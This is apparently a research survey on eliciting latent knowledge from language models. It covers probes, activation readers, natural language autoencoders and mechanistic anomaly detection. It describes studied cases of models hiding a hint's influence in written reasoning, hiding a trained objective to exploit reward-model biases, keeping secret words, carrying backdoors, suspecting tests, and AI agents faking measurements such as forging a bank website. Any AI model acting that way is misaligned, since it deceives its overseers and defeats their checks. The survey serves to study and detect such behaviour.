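A model may also have good reason to change its answer when someone disagrees, because another person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) tries to allow for this by comparing three versions of a prompt: one without an opinion, one in which an unnamed third party predicts an outcome, and one in which the user predicts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the outcome a probability of 50%, 60% and 75% in these three versions. The log-odds rise by 0.41 when the prompt includes a third party's prediction, and by another 0.69 when the prediction is the user's instead. The second increase is a better measure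 of deference to the user, but it is imperfect because users sometimes know more than an unnamed stranger, and *BASIL* expects that quoting a third party already hints at what the user thinks.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The attribution graph showed that this 0.8 came from the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer while appearing to calculate forwards. One could test this by suggesting 3 instead and seeing whether the supposed cosine drops below 0.8.

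The answer depended on what the user believed, but this doesn't mean the model had a better one that it didn't report. It probably couldn't calculate the cosine, in which case its world model contained no correct value to translate into an answer. Before describing such an answer as human simulation in ELK's sense, a researcher should check whether the network represents the correct value.

Language models often write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that models trained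 to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they begin to write their reasoning.

These probes need careful controls. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* found that probes could consistently decode the hinted option from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the end of its reasoning. But the hint is in the prompt, so the model could represent it without using it. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared its probes with classifiers that saw only the text. The probes did 15.2% better in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but the text classifiers did 8.7% better in Falcon-H1R. The Falcon-H1R probe results therefore give no evidence that the activations contain information about sycophancy beyond what is in the text.

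During training, the relevant opinion is often a grader's, so the same test applies with the grader's expected verdict in place of the user's opinion. A researcher could describe graders who would accept different answers to the same question, find the direction in the model's activations that varies with the description, and swap the activations along it. If the answer changes with the grader's expected verdict and not with the model's own estimate, the model is behaving like the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe.

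### Persuaded or merely agreeing

All these experiments assume that a user's opinion does not change the world variable. Smith and colleagues argue that this assumption can fail, because a prompt sometimes seems to change what the model believes. A model that contradicts its earlier answer may then be honestly reporting a new belief. If a user writes that the ball will curve, the network might still represent a straight path but answer "curved" to match the user's opinion, or it might start to represent a curved path and report that.

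A swap could distinguish between the two. The researcher runs the prompt with the user's opinion, but sets the world variable to the value it had without the opinion. If the answer returns to "straight", the opinion affected the answer by changing the model's prediction. If it stays "curved", the opinion affected it in some other way.

This requires a probe that detects the model's own beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained ordinary truth probes on true and false general knowledge, then applied them to false facts that researchers had implanted in a model through prompts or further training. The probes scored the implanted facts much like true ones. We would want this result if the model had come to believe them, since the goal of ELK is to elicit what the model takes to be true, even when the model is wrong. But for facts implanted by a prompt, the probes may instead be detecting what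 is presented as true in the current context.

Researchers can compare a probe's scores with other signs of belief, such as whether a model defends a claim when challenged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) made this comparison in models fine-tuned to take on personas and in models whose fine-tuning had made them misbehave more generally. In the misbehaving models, probe scores for false statements were almost unrelated to the other signs within each category of statement (*r* = −0.05). The study suggests that the signs varied too little to reveal a relationship, because these models reasoned consistently from most of the statements whatever the probe score. The result doesn't support the probe, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

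### Changing one variable at a time

Even with good probes, a swap can change both variables. Let *u* be the direction for the world variable and *v* the direction for the belief variable, both of length 1, and let *c* = *u* · *v* measure their overlap. A swap that moves the activations by *δ* along *u* also moves them by *cδ* along *v*. If *c* is 0.6, a world swap of 2 units changes the belief variable by 1.2, which might change a human simulator's answer. Overlap is likely when the researcher finds the directions in ordinary examples, where people are mostly right and the two variables are therefore correlated.

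The researcher can correct for the overlap by adding

*δ*(*u* − *cv*) / (1 − *c*²)

to the activations instead. This moves them by *δ* along *u* and not at all along *v*. In the example, the edit is 3.125*u* − 1.875*v*. Later layers may still work out the human's belief afresh from the edited world variable, for instance by predicting a different video, so the researcher also has to hold the belief variable at its original value there.

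The correction requires a larger edit as the directions become more similar, and large edits are more likely to put the network into a state that no real input would produce. In the 2022 contest, Abram Demski proposed training a reporter with edits of this general kind. The method makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give a chosen answer, then recomputes everything that depends on the changed state. A person then judges whether the reporter's other answers still make sense.

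The Alignment Research Center described a reporter that would pass this check dishonestly. It monitors one part of the predictor's computation for signs of tampering and simulates a human as long as it finds none. If it detects an edit, it treats the edit as a coded instruction to imagine, say, that the diamond is gone, and gives the answers a human would give about that imagined situation. The code can be very short, so the smallest edit will be one that uses it. This reporter could develop because the check is part of its training. A test that researchers run only after training doesn't reward such behaviour, although the network may still react to an unfamiliar state in ways unrelated to its normal processing. Taking the new values from real donor episodes, such as the garden hose episode, reduces this risk.

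A reporter that simulates a physicist gives the same answers as a direct translator for the spiral tube ("straight"), the hose and the groove, because the physicist correctly predicts the path in each case. Only the hidden magnet case distinguishes the two reporters, because knowing physics doesn't tell the physicist that the magnet is there.

The Alignment Research Center takes this further with the contest's series of increasingly careful evaluators, labelled *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on. A reporter trained on the judgements of the first *N* might learn to simulate a later one, *H*(*M*), who knows more than anyone who supplied labels. This does no harm if *H*(*M*) is right about everything, but *H*(*M*) might detect every kind of tampering that researchers can stage and still miss others. The world variable would then match what *H*(*M*) believes in every staged episode, and the reporter would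 first give a wrong answer about a theft that the researchers could not have devised.

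## Can the abstractions be read out in words, by the model or by a second model?

Researchers can only swap or probe a variable they have already thought of, so they can't train a probe for a kind of theft they haven't imagined. A description of the network's state in ordinary words might mention the theft without anyone asking about it. Researchers can get such a description by questioning the model itself or by training an activation reader, a second model that takes in the first model's activations and describes them.

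### Readers that answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained an early reader of this kind. They gave a target model (the model under study) an instruction followed by an ordinary message, such as "Be a pirate" and "What color is the sky?", and recorded its activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. One question about the pirate asks for the model's goal, and the answer is "To sail the Seven Seas". The reader starts as a copy of the target. It receives the recorded activations *a*, followed by a question *q*, and training adjusts its weights to maximise

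log *P*(answer | *a*, *q*).

Pan and colleagues left the activations at the instruction out of part of the training data, because a reader that always had them could simply learn to recover the instruction's words. Without them, the reader had to rely on whatever traces of the instruction attention had carried over to the message.

In one example, the hidden instruction told the target to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The target wrote a sentence about a codebreaker, which would suit Alan Turing equally well. The reader, given only the activations on the user's message, named information theory as the persona's most famous discovery. At uncovering hidden instructions, the reader was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which saw the user's message and the target's reply.

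Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general readers on about a million examples. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and with a task that needs no labels: predicting up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the recorded activations. To insert an activation *v*, their method adds it to the reader's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the prompt:

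*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| *v* / |*v*|,

where |*h*| is the length of *h*. The rescaling gives every inserted vector the length of the activation it joins, so one reader can handle activations from different layers.

Karvonen and colleagues then questioned these readers about models that keep secrets, which Cywiński and colleagues had built in 2025. Twenty of the models give a user hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never say it. The readers named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For other models, which follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%. The readers were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, they did worse than a method that needs no access to activations, in which the model continues a user message that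 starts with words such as "The secret is".

These readers often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence. The question can also suggest an answer. If a reader is asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it might answer yes because that would be a plausible reason for asking.

### Readers that must rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with the questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbaliser writes a description *z* of a single activation *h*, and the reconstructor *R* tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. Training minimises the average error

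*L* = E |*h* − *R*(*z*)|².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E |*h* − *h̄*|²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

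In one case study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that number instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this explanation, since a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

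They also had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. This version was trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models (models that score answers during training), and was trained to exploit 47 of those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with the autoencoder could discover the objective without searching the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done.

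### Restating the prompt

A model that reads another model's activations might be describing something other than the target's internal state. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information privileged if it is accessible only by inspecting a model's internal states, not by prompting. The reader model provides no privileged information if it recovers the prompt from the activations and answers from that, or if it answers from its own knowledge of the world.

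Li and colleagues first repeated a standard test in which a reader uses activations to supply facts, such as the currency of the United States. A LatentQA reader based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% correct over six categories, and so did the same Llama model when given the original text and no activations. With Ministral, another small model, the reader scored 61% and the text-only baseline 68%. This test therefore can't show that a reader has access to anything beyond the text.

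Next, they trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a target's input from its activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used all the activations from one layer, the answers were about as accurate as the reader's. Reconstructing the prompt and answering from it would therefore be enough to explain the reader's score, but this result doesn't show that the reader works this way.

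A third experiment tested readers on facts that only the target model had been trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with a country of origin, a favourite board game and other attributes, and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, and the Llama reader got the country right for 72% of people and the board game for 42%. When they shuffled the attributes between people, its accuracy on board games fell to 1%. Readers given activations from the shuffled model were more likely to name the old stereotyped attribute than the one the target had learned. In a version where the attributes were invented too, the readers got none right.

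The activations contained some of the information that the readers missed. In a further test with invented attributes, a linear probe was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, while the readers still scored zero. Li and colleagues conclude that simple probes extract such information more easily. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of exactly these attributes, while the readers' question-answering data was unrelated to them.

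### A second reporter

This is the ELK problem again, with the target as the predictor and the reader as the reporter. If the training answers were written by someone working from the text, a reader could match them either by translating what the target represents or by reconstructing the prompt and saying what the prompt suggests. A reader that used the second method on the vault's predictor, after the thief had put up the photograph, would reconstruct a video of an undisturbed diamond and report that the diamond is safe, as a human simulator would.

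Autoencoders seem to avoid this only partly. Their reward comes from the activations and not from anyone's opinion, but training from scratch was unstable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first taught the verbaliser to imitate descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus saw only the text and was told to say what a language model reading it "must be 'thinking about'". The verbaliser therefore starts out simulating Opus's opinion about the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Reinforcement learning corrects these biases only where doing so improves the reconstruction, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its starting point.

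Good reconstruction doesn't require a true description either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, if the predictor represented a theft only in scenes with a flickering light, "a room with a flickering light" might be enough to rebuild the whole activation without telling a human reader about the theft. The reward for mentioning the theft could also be tiny. If the theft accounts for 1% of the variance, describing it perfectly can raise the FVE by at most 0.01.

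Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this conflict in autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. Reconstruction improved throughout 500 rounds of training, but after about the first 100, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal when an old book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation had displaced details useful to an auditor.

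An autoencoder's reward also resembles one proposed in the 2022 Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest. A reporter could earn that reward by passing on information in code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so little of the information depended on the exact wording. But these changes preserve false statements, so the test doesn't show whether the descriptions are true.

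Some false statements seem to carry information. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Deleting false statements related to the topic harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, presumably because a wrong chronicle still points to the right subject. A reader can therefore earn reward for an untrue statement, though nothing suggests a deliberate code. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction even more, but the results were too noisy to show which individual statements were true.

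Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on recurring themes and give little weight to single details. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In contrast, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased as descriptions became more useful. Chen proposes rewarding a description for how well it captures the whole range of activations compatible with it, because two descriptions can imply different ranges with the same average.

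Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Doing this briefly at the end of training made claims about the text much more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. The judge compares each claim with the text and with likely continuations, and ignores claims about the model's inner state because it can't check them. The training therefore doesn't directly reward the accuracy of those claims, which are the ones people would want a reader for.

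### Tests that a restated prompt cannot pass

Karvonen and colleagues responded to Li and colleagues with their own version of the shuffled biographies. They fine-tuned models on 100 invented people, prompted them with only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and gave the activations to a reader that had no information about these people. Averaged over three open models, an untrained reader answered about 5% of open-ended questions correctly, and one with the full training answered about 14%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy was 35%. Neither the prompt nor the reader's own knowledge contained the answers, so the readers must have got some of them from the activations, though they missed most. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still treats reconstruction of the surrounding text as a serious difficulty in evaluating these readers.

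Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that Qwen3-8B represents but reports poorly, namely a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen about each in 32 ways. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. They take this as evidence of latent knowledge. But the autoencoder is a copy of Qwen with a lot of extra training, which may have taught it to draw conclusions that Qwen doesn't. The text did contain the clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. A useful control would be another copy of Qwen trained to write similar descriptions directly from the text. If its descriptions helped just as much, the gain would not have come from the activations.

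The hidden-objective audit has a similar weakness. The autoencoder began as a copy of the model with the objective, so what it said about the invented documents may have come from its own weights instead of the activations. But autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases and not reward models, which fits earlier work that found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. If the information had come from the weights, the layer should have mattered less. It would also help to run the same autoencoder on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and see whether it still mentions the documents.

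A more direct way to check that a description isn't just restating the prompt is to change the activations and leave the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing did this by adding directions for 58 concepts to Qwen's activations while it read unrelated documents. As training progressed, the descriptions named the added concepts more often, which would be impossible for a reader that only recovered the text. However, the added signal is artificial and may be much stronger than the signal from a suspicion the model hasn't stated. Ideally, the new value would come from a donor episode, as in the test with separate world and evidence variables. If a researcher swaps in "the diamond is gone" and the description still reports a safe diamond, the reader is probably describing what the video shows.

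None of this shows that the target *uses* what the reader describes. To test that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They then added the difference, suitably scaled, to the model's activations. The model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, as intended.

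Adding a direction for "mouse" could make any model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' other example avoids this problem. A prompt asked Opus for an odd number but also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually chose an even one. When they edited the description of the model's internal state to say that even numbers earn a *penalty*, the model chose odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. They conclude that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the state affects the choice, but points out that it need not be a belief, because the edit may have worked like an extra sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized.

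The same disagreement arises over whether a model believes it is being tested. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 evaluations the model never mentioned it. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. According to the critique, a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would also weaken, even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested.

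Another experiment by Bazzani and Mossing comes closest to testing what produced a particular answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. The hint had influenced Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly when the researchers removed the square, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge had to distinguish these cases using a description of the activation at the last square. The judge's scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the autoencoder helped.

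Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done with another prompt. They cite a study by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based methods predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a method that used only the transcript. This makes sense because a network doesn't need to compute the answer it would have given without the hint. To find out whether the answer depended on the hint, someone has to remove it and run the model again.

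### Content missing from the description

A description that doesn't mention a theft is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent one, partly because most autoencoders read a single layer. On six of the secret-word models, Bazzani and Mossing found that the autoencoder named the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. Descriptions also take compute. Each runs to about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 positions per transcript in their test for suspicion. In an evaluation where Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own words, because few of the sampled positions fell near the relevant passage.

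These readers may be unable to put some content into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of that model could be unable to state it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know how often this happens, and it hadn't been an obstacle in their audits. But the audits might not have revealed it, since an auditor who relies on descriptions may never learn what they left out. Probes and swaps can work even if the model has no words for a variable, although a researcher still has to find the variable.

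### The reasons a model writes down

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model's written reasoning mentions the evidence behind its forecast. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to predict real events from news articles in its prompt. They removed one article and ran the model again to measure how much the forecast and the written reasoning each changed.

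The two were weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.22. When an article had a large effect on the forecast, removing it left the reasoning essentially unchanged 23% of the time. Unacknowledged influence was rarer when the researchers inserted fabricated evidence, occurring in only 2.9% of cases.

Probes on the model's activations did better. Sarfati and colleagues had trained them to estimate whether a forecast would turn out to be correct. Changes in the probes' readings correlated with changes in the forecast at 0.57 and predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases, including cases where the written reasoning concealed the influence. The paper calls the probes lie detectors, which overstates what they show. They detect that something has shifted the model's confidence, but the researchers identified the cause by removing an article. A model can also leave out evidence without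 representing that it is doing so.

The researchers also made a larger version of the model answer immediately, before any reasoning. These answers largely matched the forecasts and confidence it reached after reasoning, and the reasoning improved accuracy only a little. When the researchers used the spread of the immediate answers to decide which questions needed reasoning, they cut the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% without losing accuracy. The model must therefore largely settle on a forecast while it reads the prompt. The written reasoning comes too late to have produced most of these forecasts. It may still describe correctly how the model chose them, but someone has to check it against the process that produced them.

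Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, attempt such a check with attribution graphs. Tracing every token of a long argument would take too much computation, so they select a few from each sentence. To do this, they take tokens the model was uncertain about, replace each in turn, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the predictions after it change. They build small attribution graphs for the most influential tokens, and a second network compresses each graph into a list of numbers. The result is a chain, sentence by sentence, that represents the internal computation. A second chain represents the written argument, and the method scores the reasoning as unfaithful if the two chains match poorly.

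Shen and colleagues report better detection of unfaithful reasoning than earlier methods on four datasets. Because nobody knows the model's true process, the datasets label reasoning as unfaithful from observable signs, and high accuracy means agreement with those signs. The score doesn't show what the model did instead of the reasoning it wrote. The method also builds the chain for the written argument from the model's own activations, averaged over each sentence, so it compares two summaries of the network's internal state rather than a circuit with the meaning of a text.

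### Asking after the answer

Asking the model why it answered as it did takes less work, but it starts a new computation. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a later question can't alter the activations that produced the original answer. The reply comes from new activations, which can draw on the whole conversation, including the question. If someone asks the vault's reporter "Did you suspect that the camera had been tampered with?", the network will represent tampering while it processes the question, whether or not it did so before. A probe or reader applied then could detect a suspicion that the question introduced.

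The reply can also use information that was available but played no part in the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model asked whether a transcript came from an evaluation may connect clues it had not connected while responding. They prefer to read a single activation from the time of the response because, they speculate, a reader that sees so little should be less able to draw new conclusions. Such a reader might also report honestly when the target model would not.

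The form of the question matters even when the model isn't being dishonest. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies. The models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A "no" from such a model would be weak evidence about what it knew when it gave an earlier answer.

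In the rigged arithmetic problem, Claude could look back over the conversation, recalculate the sum and explain that it had distrusted the tool. That explanation would be plausible even if distrust had played no part in its answer of 491. A researcher could test it by rerunning the original episode and suppressing any representation of distrust just before the answer. If the model still reported 491, distrust was probably not needed. The researcher could also replace the 491 that the model had computed in advance with a value from another problem. If the answer changed to match, the model had used its precomputed number.

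## Can an answer given for an unusual reason be detected without understanding the reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output when the internal process that produced it differs from the one that produces the same output on trusted examples. A researcher doesn't need to guess what the new process is, whereas to test whether distrust of a tool shaped an answer, they first have to think of distrust as a possible cause. Christiano proposed the idea in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, partly to catch thefts from the vault by methods nobody has imagined.

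### The normal explanation

The method starts from a trusted set. In the vault example, this set contains situations where the predictor forecasts that the camera will show the diamond and people are sure the diamond really stays. The forecast is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, consistent from several angles and unchanged from frame to frame, so something in the network must account for it. In Christiano's example, the explanation is that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

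Suppose that between two frames, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake. The frames still match, but only because the robber made an object that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation no longer applies, even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

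To state this generally, let *f* be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, *f* varies around its mean, E[*f*], for reasons that the normal explanation covers. For a new input *x*\*, the method asks how much of

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

those same reasons account for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean is 2 and the new value is 5. If the normal reasons account for 2.9 of the difference of 3, the output is normal. If they account for only 0.4, something else produced most of it. The input itself may look strange in the first case and ordinary in the second, since only the way the model handles it matters.

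This is similar to tracing a circuit without labelling its parts. If researchers know which parts of the network produce the forecast on the trusted set, they can check whether those parts alone also produce the forecast on a new input. If they don't, a part that didn't matter on the trusted set matters here, and the researchers can notice this without knowing what it represents.

Christiano also lists simpler test cases, in which a language model can produce the same output in two ways. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model thinks the character doesn't know it. A model that has just placed one event at 12:03 may place another at 12:04 because it thinks they were a minute apart, or because it thinks the second was scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first. A good detector that is given many examples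 of one mechanism should flag outputs produced by the other.

The story example resembles the difference between translating and simulating, but anomaly detection alone can't show which kind of reporter a model has. If a reporter always simulates a human, simulation is its normal process, so it reports that a stolen diamond is safe for the same reason it reports that an untouched one is safe. The detector therefore has to examine the predictor's forecast of the video, which has different causes in the two cases.

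A real network may make the same forecast for many reasons, and a few cases of tampering may have slipped into the trusted set. Christiano's solution is to make the most pessimistic plausible assumption about which reasons are good. Suppose that in 70% of trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 29.5% because the lock held, and in 0.5% because of an unnoticed fake. The researchers don't know which reasons are good, but they are confident that bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases could then be the complete set of good ones. For each new forecast, the method finds the qualifying set that explains it least. If the forecast depends on a fake, the set without the fake qualifies and explains none of it, so the method flags the forecast. The method doesn't flag a forecast that depends on the lock, because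 every qualifying set includes the lock. But it would also flag a forecast that depends on a harmless reason as rare as the fake.

Running this procedure on a real network requires a definition of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and Christiano did not yet have an adequate one. Experimenters have used statistical substitutes.

### Tampering with measurements

The camera in the vault is an example of measurement tampering, in which measurements indicate a good outcome because something has interfered with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for studying it. Each has a trusted set, where all the measurements match the truth, and an untrusted set, where they may not. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it isn't. A method's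 score is its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. During training, the methods had no access to the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault, simulated by short programs | Shine, hardness and printed contents | A robber leaves an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the printout | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
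| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | The AI forges the bank's website | The best method was well above the baselines but far from perfect |
| Rules for editing a text | Three properties of the edited text | Other rules add similar properties | The best method was above the baselines but well below the ceiling |
| Computer code | Results of test cases | A function for adding *x* and *y* returns 2*x*, and every test uses equal numbers | No method did much better than the baselines |

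The method that did best on the stories uses examples of failed tampering. If one sensor shows the diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell such inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive. This doesn't require knowing how the tampering works, but some attempts must fail visibly, and the successful attempts must resemble the failed ones inside the network. Another method is to train a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that the fakes will look least like the trusted examples.

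The poor results on code are not strong evidence against these methods. The model predicted individual test results less well (AUROC 0.77) than individual measurements in the vault (0.97), so it may have had little knowledge to detect. The results on stories are stronger evidence against the methods, because some probes trained on the trusted set had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fakes above real positives. On the vault, the paper contradicts itself, saying in one place that the four successful methods performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true outcomes, and in another that they did not.

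The vault test also left out half of the generated programs, those in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if it had been missing. Without these programs, the test can't distinguish a method that detects missing diamonds from one that detects tampering. Roger and colleagues accept both, since either could remove the incentive to tamper. The difference matters for ELK, however, because a reporter that detects only tampering can't establish whether the diamond is still there.

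### Distance from normal activations

A quirky model answers correctly for Alice but follows a faulty rule for Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to detect when such a model was following Bob's rule. With only two names, a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing, so they gave each role 16 names. The trusted set used easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with twelve other names from each role.

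Their simplest detectors measure how far the activations *h* lie from the average *μ* on the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance,

*d* = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)],

allows for how much the activations normally vary, which the covariance matrix *Σ* describes. As an invented example, suppose two uncorrelated units both average 0 on the trusted set, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Activations of (1, 0) then have a distance of 1, while (0, 1) has a distance of 10, because the second unit almost never moves that far. Other detectors compared each episode with its nearest trusted neighbours, or used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer.

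The Mahalanobis distance achieved an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B across datasets and layers. Some detectors could also use the unlabelled test examples, which is realistic if researchers are willing to improve a detector after the first failures. The best of these averaged 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Results differed greatly between tasks. The table gives the average over all detectors, followed by the best single result.

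| Dataset | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (best 1.00) | 0.93 (best 1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (best 1.00) | 0.92 (best 1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (best 0.99) | 0.49 (best 0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (best 0.76) | 0.53 (best 0.74) |

The best results are optimistic, since nobody could know in advance which detector and layer to choose. The detectors also did poorly on Llama for the other three non-arithmetic datasets, but Johnston and colleagues found that Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on those test questions, so there was nothing to detect. The population dataset has another problem, because the correct answer was "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard one. This extreme shift may have hidden the anomaly in Llama, though it didn't in Mistral. The failure on the sentiment dataset is the most convincing,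 because the models followed different rules for the two groups and the detectors still did badly.

Christiano's proposal concerns identical outputs with different causes. Johnston and colleagues tested this case by separately scoring questions to which Alice and Bob would give the same answer. The Mahalanobis distance did at least as well on these (0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama) as on questions where their answers differ (0.79 and 0.71). This is encouraging, but the detector may have detected something simpler than a difference in reasoning. The model has to represent which group a name belongs to in order to switch between rules, and a detector could respond to that representation alone.

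Using more detectors of this sort wouldn't help much, because the scores of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers. All the detectors did poorly when the two groups' average activations were close together compared with the spread within each group. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods might be useful in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and more realistic tests.

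### Disturbing the weights

An adversary can also train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by making many small random changes to the model's weights and checking which answers get worse together. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should make the model worse at both.

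Let *ℓ*(*z*; *w*) be the loss on a trusted example *z* when the weights are *w*, and let *ŷ* be the answer that the unchanged model gives to a new input *x*. The score is

average over *z* of the correlation between *ℓ*(*z*; *w*) and *ℓ*(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*),

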